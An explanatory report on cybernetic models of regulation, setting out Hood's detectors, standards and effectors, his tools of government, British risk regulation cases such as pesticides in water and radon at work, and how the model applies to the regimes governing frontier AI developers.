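# Cybernetic models of regulatory regimes: detectors, standard setting and effectors, and their use on frontier AI

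## Regulation described as a control system

Cybernetic models treat regulation as a control system, which compares what is happening with a standard and acts to reduce the difference. The vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the general study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations, which took shape in the 1940s. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, applied it to the study of government in *The Tools of Government* (1983), and other scholars have since used versions of it to study subjects as different as pesticide residues and dangerous dogs. Most public argument about regulation concerns what the rule should be. The model's practical appeal is that it also makes people ask how anyone will know whether firms follow the rule and what will happen if they don't.

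The usual starting point is a household thermostat. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the air temperature, and the device compares the two. It switches the boiler on at 18 degrees and off at 20, and the cycle repeats when the room cools. Engineers call this feedback, because the boiler's effect on the room returns to the sensor as a new reading, which determines what the device does next. The thermostat therefore works without anyone predicting how cold the night will be or who will leave a window open.

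Regulators enforce a limit on a contaminant in drinking water through the same loop, with people and offices in place of the sensor and the switch. Arsenic, for example, dissolves out of rock into groundwater and causes cancer over years of exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows at most 10 micrograms per litre. Water suppliers take samples and laboratories measure them. A supplier whose water goes over the limit has to sample every quarter, and the regulator then compares the average of the last four quarters with the limit. If the readings are 8, 13, 12 and 11, the average is 11, so the supplier is in breach. It has to tell its customers and bring the level down by mixing in cleaner water, drilling another well or installing a filter. If it does nothing, the regulator can order it to act and fine it. The next samples show whether the correction worked.

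If *s* is the standard and *m* is the measurement, the water regulator's rule is to act while *m* − *s* is greater than zero. The thermostat's rule is to act while the difference is negative, because it corrects temperatures that are too low.

### The parts of the loop

The legal scholar Colin Scott gives the general definition in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, following a 2001 book by Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin. Any system of control has a standard, goal or set of values. It also has a mechanism of monitoring or feedback, through which somebody compares what seems to be happening with that standard. The third component is some form of action, triggered by the monitoring, to bring the two back into line. In classical regulation, these components are typically a legal rule, an agency or self-regulatory body that monitors firms, and a sanction for breach.

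The terms for these parts vary slightly between authors. Here, *standard setting* fixes the goal, rule or threshold against which others judge behaviour (the 10 micrograms), and some authors call whoever does this the director. The *detector* (the samplers and laboratories) gathers information about the behaviour. The *effector* changes the behaviour. Effectors include fines, grants towards a new filter, visits from an engineer who explains the problem, and valves that shut automatically. A *regulatory regime* is all of the rules, bodies and practices, public and private, that together control one risk or activity, so the arsenic regime includes the private laboratory as well as the EPA.

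This scheme has no separate component for comparing what is detected with the standard. The comparison is trivial in a thermostat and fairly easy wherever the standard is a number. It is much harder when a rule requires, say, "adequate" precautions, because someone must decide what the rule means before anyone can say whether a firm has broken it. Scott cites research which found that the people involved often lack a common understanding of how to interpret regulatory rules.

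Scott's definition also specifies that the action brings the controlled variables into line *as the monitoring component perceives them*. The system therefore controls the actual variables only to the extent that its readings reflect them. A thermostat fixed above a radiator will keep the air there at 20 degrees and leave the rest of the room cold. A supplier with two wells that samples only the cleaner one can pass every test while half its customers drink water over the limit.

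The parts of the model are functions, and different organisations can perform them. According to Scott, the United States is unusual in how often it gives a single agency the power to make rules, monitor firms and apply sanctions. In most other developed countries, legislatures write the rules, a mixture of departments, specialist agencies and private bodies does the monitoring, and the courts keep the power to punish. Scott credits the "cybernetic trio of detectors, directors and effectors" with helping scholars to see how common such splits are in *Regulating the Public Sector*, his short appreciation of Hood's work. The functions are sometimes split in the United States too. For drinking water, a federal agency sets the arsenic limit, the suppliers take the samples, and in nearly every state a state agency takes action against offenders.

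### What happens when a part is missing

If the arsenic limit stands but nobody takes samples, conscientious suppliers with money will probably still treat their water. But the regulator can't tell them from the others, and a supplier with a contaminated well may not know it, because arsenic has no taste or colour. Regimes commonly fail this way. Scott notes that students of regulation had long remarked on the tendency to introduce new norms without adequate means of enforcing or implementing them. One reason is that a legislature can pass a limit quickly, but laboratories and inspectors have to be funded every year.

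Regulators sometimes monitor without a standard, and this can be deliberate. Between 2013 and 2015, the EPA had water suppliers test for six PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that had no enforceable national limit. The agency needed to know how widespread the chemicals were before it could choose limits, and it set the first ones in 2024. Until then, a supplier that found PFAS in its water had no national limit to compare the result with and, unless its state required it, no duty to remove them.

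A regime can also set a limit and collect samples, yet fail to correct a breach. Imagine a laboratory that reports 11 micrograms, above the limit, every quarter. The figure goes into a public database, but the supplier, a village with three hundred customers and no money for a filter, carries on as before. A fine would not obviously help. The village needs a grant or a pipe to the next town. So a regime can have an effector that would work well against a large company cutting corners, and still have none that works for this village.

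A regime can have a working effector even if its inspectors seldom prosecute. Scott reports that enforcement is often patchy, and often seeks an agreed solution with the firm rather than a formal sanction. Patchy enforcement is a weakness, but seeking agreement may not be, because persuasion also changes behaviour. The test is whether the arsenic level falls.

Most real regimes have all three components, but one is weak, which is a more complicated problem than a missing component. The section below on the law of requisite variety covers how far a weak component limits the others.

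### Closed loops and open loops

The thermostat and the arsenic limit are both examples of *closed-loop* control, in which the system's next action depends on what it has just observed. An *open-loop* system acts without observing first. A timer that runs the boiler from six to nine every morning is open-loop, so it heats the room even when the room is already warm.

Some regulation also works like a timer. Scott does not use the engineers' term, but it fits his example of a concrete parking bollard. A traffic warden looks at the car, consults the rule and decides whether to write a ticket, whereas a bollard keeps out every car, even in an emergency that a warden would consider a good excuse. Software can work the same way. A DVD player built to read only the discs of one region enforces that limit without inspectors or penalties.

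A bollard keeps cars out without a detector of its own, but it still depends on observation that a planner did once, in advance. The planner decided where cars should not go, judged how wide they are, and placed the bollard accordingly. The arrangement works as long as conditions stay within what the planner foresaw. If a motorcycle drives through the gap, the bollard does not stop it, and nobody finds out.

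A blanket ban falls somewhere between the two. If lead pipes are banned, the regulator doesn't have to measure lead at every tap, so the ban is open-loop with respect to the contaminant. But a ban doesn't physically prevent violations the way a bollard does. A plumber can still install lead pipes, so someone has to inspect new buildings. The regime therefore still needs a detector, but one that checks the pipework, which is easier than testing the water.

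Which kind is better depends on the harm. A closed loop can cope with things its designers never thought of, but it responds only after a deviation has occurred, and the deviation may itself be the disaster. A few bad quarters are tolerable for a poison that builds up over decades, but when harms are sudden and permanent, the case for acting before any observation is much stronger, even if doing so stops some activity that would have been harmless.

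### From Wiener to Hood

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steersman, and in 1834 the French physicist André-Marie Ampère used *cybernétique* as a name for a future art of governing. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the word its modern sense in *Cybernetics* (1948), which treated control and communication "in the animal and the machine" as a single subject. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, added the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator can hold outcomes steady only as far as the variety of its responses allows.

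Karl Deutsch brought the idea into political science with *The Nerves of Government* (1963), which proposed looking at government less as a matter of power and more as a matter of steering, and so at how information reaches decision-makers and what they do with it. The British consultant Stafford Beer applied it to management in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). In the preface to a later edition, Beer remarked that "the firm" had been too narrow a phrase even in 1972, because people were already applying his methods to other enterprises, especially government.

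One of those governments was Salvador Allende's in Chile, which recruited Beer before the coup of 1973. The episode hurt the field's reputation. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes how people came to associate management cybernetics with central planning and widely dismissed it. It also argues that the method is entirely consistent with market capitalism and deserves a second look. That seems right as far as the logic goes, because the control loop describes a water company's own quality department as well as it does a ministry.

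In Britain in the 1970s, Andrew Dunsire, a scholar of public administration, asked how the people at the top of a bureaucracy keep control of what happens further down. He and Hood worked together and published *Bureaumetrics* in 1981. According to Scott, they built on Beer's work and treated problems of public management as problems of control. Hood's *The Tools of Government* (1983) concentrates on detectors and effectors, the points at which a government meets the society around it. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, gives standard setting an equal place beside them. Scott describes the resulting scheme as a standard analytical frame for regulation scholars.

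These scholars borrowed mostly the loop and the names of its parts from cybernetics, and largely left out the mathematics. This limits how far the model can be relied on, because a control engineer can calculate whether a given thermostat will keep a given room at a steady temperature, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for a regulator.

### Frontier AI developers and the regimes that apply to them

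The second half of the report applies the model to *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China has several more, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table lists the main regimes as of early October 2026, and the report describes their requirements later.

| Regime | Who it covers | Responsible body | In force |
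|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the largest | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
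| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to testing | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute; institute founded November 2023 |
| US federal arrangements | Companies that enter voluntary agreements | Among others, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce | No statute |

This group also includes Illinois' SB 315, another state measure aimed at frontier developers. The British institute and the American federal arrangements count as regimes here even though they are not laws, because the term covers bodies and practices as well as rules.

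None of these existed when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out what a regime for such models would need. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It argued that these models would be hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread through theft, imitation or publication by the developer.

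The paper proposes three "building blocks" that closely match the parts of the control loop. Processes for developing safety standards correspond to standard setting. Registration and reporting requirements, meant to give regulators "visibility", are detectors, and the paper adds audits and legal protection for whistleblowers. Mechanisms to ensure compliance are effectors. They range from voluntary certification, through public naming and fines, to a licence that a company would need before widely deploying a model, or perhaps even before developing one.

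The match is imperfect because the compliance block also contains detectors, namely powers to investigate companies and inspect their sites. Anderljung and colleagues themselves say that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information. They call licensing more preventative than enforcement by a supervisory authority, which punishes a breach after the fact, and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities. In the terms used above, a licence is not a bollard, because the regulator still examines each case, but it does so before the release and can stop it if it finds a problem.

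The paper's description of the world is now out of date, but some of its details lasted. In 2023 it reported that standards for the most advanced models were at an early stage, that nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and that what visibility regulators had came mostly from private efforts. It suggested a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training as one simple way of deciding whom to cover, and estimated that the computing alone would cost around $100 million or more. California later used the same number to define a frontier model.

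The paper does not seem to have taken its three parts from cybernetics. Its 286 references include nothing by Hood, Scott, Wiener, Ashby, Deutsch or Beer. The closest is a textbook on regulation, cited for what makes a good legal definition, whose writers include Robert Baldwin, Hood's co-author on the 2001 book. For the importance of information, the paper draws on American law reviews. Anderljung and colleagues apparently arrived at the same division independently. This is some evidence that the division is a natural one, but fairly weak evidence, since anyone listing what a regime needs is likely to include a rule, a way of checking and a way of making people comply.

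## Hood's tools of government: how the state gathers information and acts

Governments need resources, such as inspectors, money or legal powers, to build detectors and effectors. Hood (1983), in *The Tools of Government*, lists four kinds of resource. A government can use each kind either to find things out or to change what people do, which gives eight basic kinds of tool. Hood meant the list to be complete, and Page and McLean, in their British Academy memoir *Christopher Cropper Hood*, describe the scheme as covering every policy instrument that a government can employ.

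### The four resources

*Nodality* is being in the middle of an information network. A government hears from many people, and many people listen to it, so it can collect and pass on information that nobody else has. *Treasure* is money, or anything that people exchange as freely as money. *Authority* is the official power to demand, forbid, guarantee or judge. *Organisation* is a stock of people and the buildings and equipment they use.

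A city that wants fewer wood-burning stoves can tell residents what the smoke does to their lungs, forbid the stoves, pay residents to replace them, or send a crew to take them away. Gestiopolis' *Government as a toolkit*, a short summary of the opening chapter of the later edition of Hood's book, distinguishes the four resources by what they affect. Nodality affects what you know and think, authority affects your rights and duties, treasure affects your bank balance, and organisation affects your surroundings or even your body.

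Real programmes combine these tools. A stove ban rests on authority, but it also needs a public notice (nodality) and people to knock on doors (organisation). The categories are closer to components of a programme than to types of programme, so it is useful to ask which one a programme relies on most.

### Detectors

A health department that wants to know about measles can use all four resources. *Nodal receivers* pick up whatever reaches the department because of its position, without payment or compulsion. For example, a head teacher rings to say that half a class is off sick, or an official reads about it in the local paper. The department can use *rewards* to buy information, such as a pharmacy chain's sales figures for fever medicine. It can also use *requisitions* to compel people to hand information over. Doctors in England, for example, are legally required to report suspected cases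 of measles.

Hood calls detectors made from organisation *ergonomic detectors*, meaning physical devices and layouts that bring things into view. They include turnstiles, which everybody has to pass through, and scanners, which may be fixed, mobile or hidden. Sewage sampling equipment is a modern example. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage although no doctor had reported a patient with polio. Officials could not have obtained this information by requisition, because nobody had it.

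Hood also separates *passive* detection, in which government waits for information to arrive, from *active* detection, in which it goes looking. All four kinds of detector come in both forms. Passive detection includes the head teacher's call, a poster offering a reward to informants, the doctor's duty to notify (once in place), and a fixed camera at an airport gate. Active detection includes the official's reading, a detective with a budget seeking out a particular informant, officials using a legal power to question travellers off a particular flight, and a team taking a portable scanner to passengers.

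Passive detection is cheap, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to report it. When no reports come in, the department can't tell whether there is no measles or nobody has recognised it. Active detection can find things that people would rather hide, but it costs more, and officials have to guess where to look.

### Effectors

Hood sorts effectors mainly by how narrowly government aims them. Some act on a named person or organisation, some on a group and some on everybody.

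The tools of nodality are messages. A tax office sends a *bespoke message* when it answers one caller's question, a *group-targeted message* when it writes to all new businesses, and a *broadcast message* when it advertises a deadline on television.

Payments range from customised to open. A *contract* pays a named supplier for doing something specific, while a *transfer* gives a named recipient money without a specific service in return. A *bounty* is open to anyone who does something the government wants, such as handing in a gun. Other open payments, such as child benefits, go to everyone with a certain status.

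Hood calls the effectors based on authority *tokens*, which are official statements that change somebody's legal position. They differ in how much they constrain. A *certificate* attests to a fact, such as that a car has passed its safety test. A *conditional* is a promise to act if something happens, such as a guarantee of bank deposits. An *enablement* permits an activity, as a fishing licence does, and a *constraint* requires or forbids one. A government can address a constraint to one factory, all factories or the whole population.

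With organisation, the government carries out the task itself, which Hood calls direct action or *treatment*. An ambulance crew treats one person, police officers steer a football crowd away from a station, and a flood barrier protects everyone behind it. The parking bollard described earlier is another example.

A government needs good detection to aim its tools at particular people. It can broadcast a warning about drink-driving without knowing who drives drunk, but to fine a drunk driver it needs a name and some proof. A government with weak detectors therefore has to rely more on general tools, which also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

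### Tax collection in eight cells

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and its partner agencies use all eight kinds of tool.

| Resource | To detect | To effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | *Nodal receivers*: unpaid tip-offs about evasion; officials reading advertisements for cash work | *Messages*: an answer to one caller; letters to people who own cryptocurrency; a public reminder of the April deadline |
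| Treasure | *Rewards*: 15 to 30 per cent of the proceeds for informants in large cases | *Payments*: commission for private debt collectors; tax credits that anyone eligible can claim by filing a return |
| Authority | *Requisitions*: the annual return; reports from employers and banks; a summons for somebody's records | *Tokens*: a certificate of good standing for a charity; a payment plan; a duty on employers to withhold tax from wages |
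| Organisation | *Ergonomic detectors*: red dye in untaxed diesel | *Treatment*: staff who help people to fill in their returns; agents who seize a debtor's truck |

The dye in untaxed diesel is an example of an ergonomic detector. Farmers can buy diesel without paying road tax if they don't use it on the road. Suppliers dye this fuel red, so an inspector who dips a tube into a truck's tank can see at once whether the driver has paid the tax.

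Other income is harder for the IRS to detect. A roofer might take half his payments in cash and leave them off his return, and homeowners don't have to tell the IRS what they paid him. A neighbour or former bookkeeper might report him, but the sums are too small for the guaranteed percentage in the table. The annual return is a requisition, but the roofer fills it in himself.

His sister works in an office. Her employer withholds tax from her wages and sends the IRS a record of them, which a computer compares with her return. The IRS estimates that people misreport about 1 per cent of wage income, and about 55 per cent of income that is subject to little or no reporting by anyone else. Detection explains only part of this gap. Withholding also takes the tax before an employee can spend it, and people who want to hide income may choose jobs that let them. But the brother and sister face the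 same penalties for fraud, so a difference in penalties can't explain the gap.

The example also shows that the cells depend on each other. The IRS uses authority to make employers report, but it needs organisation, in this case clerks and computers, to process the reports.

### How resources run out, and how to choose between them

Each resource has its own limit. Gestiopolis lists them as credibility for nodality, legal standing for authority, solvency for treasure and capacity for organisation.

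Governments lose credibility when they waste it. From 2002 to 2011, the US government published a colour-coded terrorism alert that never fell below yellow, the middle of five levels, and much of the public stopped paying attention. Authority fails when somebody successfully challenges it. In January 2022, the US Supreme Court blocked a federal rule that would have required the employers of about 84 million workers to mandate vaccination or weekly tests for COVID-19. Spending reduces the money a government has left, and its organisation is limited because an inspector can be in only one factory at a time.

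This difference matters to Hood because he wants governments to economise on the resources that are depleted by use. Nodality and authority can renew themselves. An accurate warning makes people more likely to believe the next one, and issuing a command doesn't reduce the number a government can issue later. By this reasoning, a government should see whether information or a rule will do before it hires staff or spends money.

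Hood gives four tests for a good choice of tool. The government should consider the alternatives before choosing. The tool should suit the job. It should be morally acceptable, which rules out some methods that would work. And it should achieve its effect with as little effort as possible.

Hood's test of economy of effort counts both the burden on the public and the drain on government. He borrows Adam Smith's complaint about taxes that expose people to "trouble, vexation, and oppression". The two often conflict. An annual tax return is cheap for the government because taxpayers do most of the work, and the IRS estimates that the average individual return takes about 13 hours. Paying people to volunteer the same information would bother them less but cost the Treasury far more. Hood offers no formula for weighing one burden against the other, so two officials could apply his tests carefully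 and still choose different tools.

### What the scheme leaves out

Hood deliberately left goal-setting out of his 1983 book. According to a memorial from All Souls College (2025), where he had been a fellow, his interest in control began when he was an undergraduate at York, where he studied with Andrew Dunsire. Drawing on Dunsire's background in engineering, Hood approached his research through all three components of control, including directors, the component that sets goals.

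Hood's justification was that he wanted to describe government from the outside, where citizens come into contact with it. A citizen deals with the tax form and the inspector, but not with the cabinet committee that set the tax rate. Governments usually describe their work by its purpose, such as health or defence. Hood asks readers to unlearn this habit because a government's possible purposes are endless, while the same few tools serve all of them. For example, tax collectors and epidemiologists both send out compulsory forms.

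The restriction has drawbacks, some of which the book's later edition acknowledges. According to Gestiopolis's summary of the caveats, the scheme does not cover the tools that governments use to control their own agencies. It treats government as a single actor, when in practice it consists of many bodies that often squabble and work at cross purposes. It also starts by treating society as a whole, although people differ in their standing as citizens, partial citizens or non-citizens. The grid also has no separate cell for what Dunsire later called collibration, which is steering by tilting the balance between opposed interests.

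These simplifications are reasonable in a catalogue of tools, but they are a serious problem when explaining why a particular regime fails. If the police and the tax office each hold half the evidence against a smuggler and won't share it, the grid shows two working detectors. It also shows nothing wrong when a regulator efficiently enforces a bad rule. The standard-setting component added in 2001 deals with this second problem.

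### The 2007 revision and Hood's retrospective

Hood rewrote the book with Helen Margetts, a political scientist who works on government and the internet. *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (Hood and Margetts, 2007) kept the four resources and the two uses. It gave more space to how government gets information and how its tools had changed over time, and added a chapter on rival approaches.

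Hood and Margetts also rearranged the material by resource. The original covers the effectors and then the detectors, whereas each of their chapters covers both uses of one resource. The chapters run in the order nodality, authority, treasure and organisation, so the initials spell NATO. The new arrangement suits the internet, because a single system now often both gathers information and acts. A tax office's website, for example, answers people's questions and also records what confuses them.

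In their account, digital technology changes how well the tools work but does not add a fifth resource. Databases make it much cheaper to target a group, for example by writing only to taxpayers whose returns look unusual. Nodality becomes less secure, because someone with a tax question may ask a search engine and never contact the government.

In *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers*, Hood (2007) considered whether his scheme had gone out of date. He sorted the research on policy instruments into three strains. The first treats types of institution, such as public corporations, as tools. The second studies the politics of choosing a tool. The third is the generic strain, which includes his own work and tries to describe tools without reference to any particular institution or technology.

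Hood argued that these strains mostly address different questions, so they do not compete. The institutional strain is for judging whether a public corporation would run the railways well. Why a minister preferred a public corporation is a question about politics, and the generic strain is for finding out what else the minister could have done.

Hood also thought that the generic analysis was outdated only on the surface, and he went further, arguing that changing technology makes a technology-free scheme more necessary. A paper return from 1983 and one filed from a phone are both requisitions, so a researcher can compare them. His argument is persuasive as far as comparison goes, but the scheme can miss important changes of degree. For example, the IRS collected reports from employers and banks long before it could match nearly all of them with people's returns, and the grid puts both situations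 in the same cell.

*All tools are informational now* (2022), a chapter first printed in 2014, praises Hood's classification but questions the boundaries between its cells, arguing that every instrument depends on communication. A new tax rate changes behaviour only if people hear about it, so the differences between instruments may be smaller than they look. This applies to most laws and payments, but less to organisation, since a flood barrier protects people who have never heard of it and withholding collects tax from employees who don't know their rate.

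### Whether tools are neutral

The French political scientists Pierre Lascoumes and Patrick Le Galès object to the image of a toolkit. In 2007, in the same issue of the journal *Governance* as Hood's retrospective, they argued that a policy instrument reflects a view of the problem and of how the state should relate to the people it governs, so it is not a neutral device for reaching a goal the government has already chosen. An instrument also has effects of its own, whatever its official purpose, and it creates inertia because people organise their work around it and then resist changing it.

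British income tax is a good example. Until 1990, the law treated a married woman's income as her husband's. He was normally responsible for the tax return, so she had to tell him what she earned, but he had no duty to tell her his own earnings. The return therefore gave husbands a right to information about their wives as well as raising revenue. The example also shows the inertia, since the government published a discussion paper on reform in 1980 and the change took effect ten years later, though reforms can be slow for other reasons.

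Hood's grid classifies the returns used before and after 1990 as the same tool, an authority-based requisition, so it hides a political choice that mattered to millions of people.

The best reply builds on Hood's argument about different questions. A classification can be independent of particular institutions and technologies without implying that the tools are politically neutral. It may even help expose the politics, because showing that a government chose compulsion is hard without a list of the alternatives. Hood's tests for choosing a tool also include a moral one, which would be pointless if the tools were interchangeable.

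The reply works as a defence of the classification, but not of every use of it. An official who treats the eight cells as a menu and compares the options only by cost and effectiveness makes the mistake that Lascoumes and Le Galès describe. To notice what was wrong with the old tax return, the official would have to look beyond the choice of cell and examine who has to disclose what to whom.

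## Risk regulation regimes: the three components in nine British cases

Hood's toolkit lists what a government can do about a risk, but it doesn't explain why the same government regulates one risk strictly and another barely at all. In Britain in the 1990s, the law allowed almost no pesticide in drinking water. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into buildings from the ground, could cause 2,000 lung cancer deaths a year, yet the government only recommended a limit for homes. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin compared nine British regimes to find out what causes such differences.

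The study of the nine British cases described each regime by its information gathering (the detector), standard setting and behaviour modification (the effector). *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) had already compared the regimes for radon in homes, dangerous dogs and pesticides in this way, including the activities of other institutions as well as the state.

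The three authors summarised the book in *Risk&Regulation* (2001), the magazine of their London research centre, the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation. They wrote that the three components in real regimes sometimes work together, sometimes work against each other and sometimes don't exist.

### The nine regimes and the grid

The nine regimes dealt with attacks by dangerous dogs outside the home, radon in homes, radon in workplaces, benzene in the outdoor air, benzene at work, reoffending by released paedophiles, deaths and injuries from vehicles on local roads, pesticide residues in food, and pesticide residues in drinking water. Benzene is a cancer-causing chemical found in vehicle exhaust.

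The book analyses all nine cases with the same grid, which Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* reproduces. Its three columns are the components. The upper three rows cover the regime's *context*: the type of risk, the public's preferences and attitudes, and the organised interests around it. The lower three cover its *content*: *size* (how much regulation there is), *structure* (how the regime is organised and where its resources go) and *style* (the working habits and attitudes of the people in it). Each row applies separately to each component, so the grid has eighteen cells.

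The separate columns are useful because a regime can be large in one and tiny in another. Britain in the early 1980s had an extremely strict limit on pesticides in water but saw no need for much monitoring. A single score for the whole regime would have fallen somewhere in the middle and misrepresented both the limit and the monitoring.

### Pesticides in drinking water: a strict standard that ministers waived

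*Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001), an article from the same project, gives the fullest account of this case. For a long time the only standard was a legal duty to supply "wholesome" water, a word that no law defined. Then a European directive of 1980 limited pesticides in drinking water to 0.1 parts per billion. Hood and Rothstein call this a "surrogate-zero" level. It expressed the view that drinking water should contain no pesticide, even in harmless amounts.

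The detector was weak from the start because British officials assumed that most water met the limit and so saw no need for extensive monitoring. Research in the early 1980s then found that water in many places, particularly in England, exceeded the limit.

A thermostat would have responded to a reading like that by switching on the boiler. The government instead cited scientific advice that most of the breaches were harmless and campaigned unsuccessfully for Europe to replace the limit with generally looser ones based on health. Meanwhile, ministers formally told suppliers they could ignore the European limit as long as they met the government's own health-based limits. The state owned the suppliers and wanted to avoid the cost of cleaning the water.

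Both weak components improved after 1989, when the government privatised the water industry in England and Wales. The new rules required companies to monitor pesticides, make the results public and propose plans for dealing with breaches. The companies spent about £2 billion and now generally meet the limit. They had little reason to resist, because the price controls let them pass the full cost to households, who couldn't switch to another supplier. The government also no longer had a reason to hide the results. The limit stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the change in who would pay to meet it.

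The model can explain why the regime began to hit its target, but it can't be used to judge whether the limit was justified, and so whether the regime succeeded. If the scientific advice was right, households paid £2 billion largely to remove traces that would not have harmed them.

### Radon at work: a cheap remedy that inspectors seldom used

The regime for radon at work had nearly the opposite problem. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) describes a legal limit and an effector that worked well when used. Regulations had covered radon in workplaces since 1985. A test cost an average of £160, and the building work to lower the level cost about £1,500. One council in the Midlands wrote to 500 businesses asking them to test and had to serve enforcement notices on only 18 that refused. None of the inspectors Rothstein interviewed knew of a firm that had tested positive and then refused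 to fix the problem.

The detector, however, hardly functioned. A senior expert at the government's radiation advisory board told Rothstein informally that fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces in England and Wales had tested for radon, and that testing them all would take over twenty years at the current rate. At the average rate since 1985 it would take about 170 years, so either testing had recently sped up a great deal or these figures are very rough. The same expert suggested that radon at work might cause up to 250 lung cancers a year, similar to the number of deaths from workplace accidents. Some scientists thought the official estimates of radon's danger were too high, but the regulators accepted them.

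Rothstein's explanation starts with what inspectors were used to looking for. Most were generalists who concentrated on hazards they could see, and radon can't be detected without special equipment. The few radiation specialists spent their time on artificial sources in places such as hospitals and nuclear sites. Inspectors also considered how far an employer was to blame for a hazard, and employers seem less to blame for a gas that comes out of the ground. Unions and the public rarely raised the subject, and pursuing it didn't help anyone's career. "There is not a lot of kudos in pushing radon," an official at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, told him.

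He calls this *institutional attenuation*, meaning processes within an organisation that weaken inspectors' awareness of a risk or their sense that the rules about it matter. With water, by contrast, ministers knew about the breaches and had a financial reason to tolerate them. Nobody gained much from ignoring radon. Employers were mostly willing to act, but few had heard of the problem and few inspectors told them about it.

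### Market failure, public opinion and organised interests

The simplest of the three explanations tested for this variety is *market failure*. On this view, the government acts only where people can't cheaply find out about a risk or avoid it, and where suing afterwards is no real substitute. Even then it does the minimum. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) compared this prediction with each of the three components in the regimes for radon at home, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues and outdoor benzene. Only the dogs regime fitted, though not completely. The others had more regulation than predicted in some respects and less in others.

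Britain's regulation of pesticides in drinking water was stricter in some ways and weaker in others than correcting market failures required. A household can't taste a trace of pesticide or change its water supplier, so a government correcting market failures would monitor the water, set a limit that prevents harm and enforce it. Before 1989, Britain's limit was stricter than its own advisers thought necessary, but there was little monitoring and ministers had waived the rule. Market failure also explains benzene regulation poorly. A pedestrian can't easily detect benzene or avoid breathing it, and scientists had known for almost thirty years that it causes cancer. Yet until the 1990s the British government collected little or no information on it and set no legal maximum.

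Public opinion is a better explanation, mainly for standard setting. The European limit on pesticides in water matched what the public wanted. Parliament passed the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which singled out four types of dog, on little more information than newspaper headlines. The study notes that governments tend to pay more attention to front pages than to careful surveys, so "public opinion" here often means the press. Such pressure probably falls on standards because a minister can announce a new rule within days and journalists can report it, while routine monitoring, such as testing water samples, would rarely make the news.

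Opinion can influence detectors too. A council's food inspector told Rothstein that choosing what to look for could be "politically-driven fire fighting", and that inspectors would test for pesticide residues if the public, the local press or councillors pushed them to.

Organised interests had more influence on how the government collected and used information and on when a standard took effect. Pressure from police and probation officers led to the register of released paedophiles in 1997. Three years later the same groups, together with human rights campaigners, kept it confidential despite an aggressive media campaign. Environmental groups and the public got the air quality standard they wanted, but the transport lobby delayed it by several years. In 1997 the British government set a benzene target of 5 parts per billion that would apply only from 2004, and the European Union later chose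 about 1.5 for 2010. According to Hood and Rothstein, officials had calculated that better engines and fuels would make these targets achievable by those dates without much difficulty.

None of the three explanations accounts for how police enforced the Dangerous Dogs Act. After briefly enforcing it, constables went back to the traditional view that every dog has one free bite. This kept the public on their side and reduced their own risk of being bitten. Researchers at the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation call such habits the regime's "inner life", which is hard to change by decree. The radon inspectors are another example.

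In these cases the public mostly influenced the rule, while lobbies and the habits of front-line staff mostly influenced how it was monitored and enforced. This is a tendency in the study's examples, which were not counted, and the food inspector's answer goes against it. But it would explain why a strict rule so often sits beside weak monitoring or enforcement, since the people who demanded the rule have usually turned to other issues by the time anyone has to apply it.

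### What happens when people demand openness

If detectors are weak, an obvious remedy is to make regulators collect more information and publish it. Hood and Rothstein studied how far this had happened in six policy areas. The table gives their main findings on information and their scores for openness.

| Area | Who had to collect information | What the public could see | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
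| Radon in homes | Nobody, though the government surveyed it | Levels by district, not by house | Low |
| Dangerous dogs | Nobody, apart from a register of four types and separate rules in Northern Ireland | No duty to publish anything | Medium |
| Road accidents | Local authorities, with a duty to report accidents | Accident statistics | Medium to high |
| Benzene outdoors | Nobody until 1997, then mainly local authorities | Measured levels, from the 1990s | Rose from low to medium or high |
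| Released paedophiles | Nobody until 1997, then the police | Nothing, except as a last resort | Stayed low |
| Pesticides in food and water | Suppliers, at first under a general duty to check fitness for consumption | Water results after 1989; names of food suppliers from 1999 | Rose from low to medium |

Only the regimes for benzene, paedophiles and pesticides had come under strong pressure to be more open. The home radon regime had started with little openness and stayed that way because nobody pressed for more.

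Hood and Rothstein considered three ways organisations might respond to pressure: complying straightforwardly, absorbing the demand and carrying on much as before, or retreating in stages until they accepted openness as a value of their own. They found some evidence for each, but only drinking water came close to completing the staged retreat. A wish to limit blame best explained the responses.

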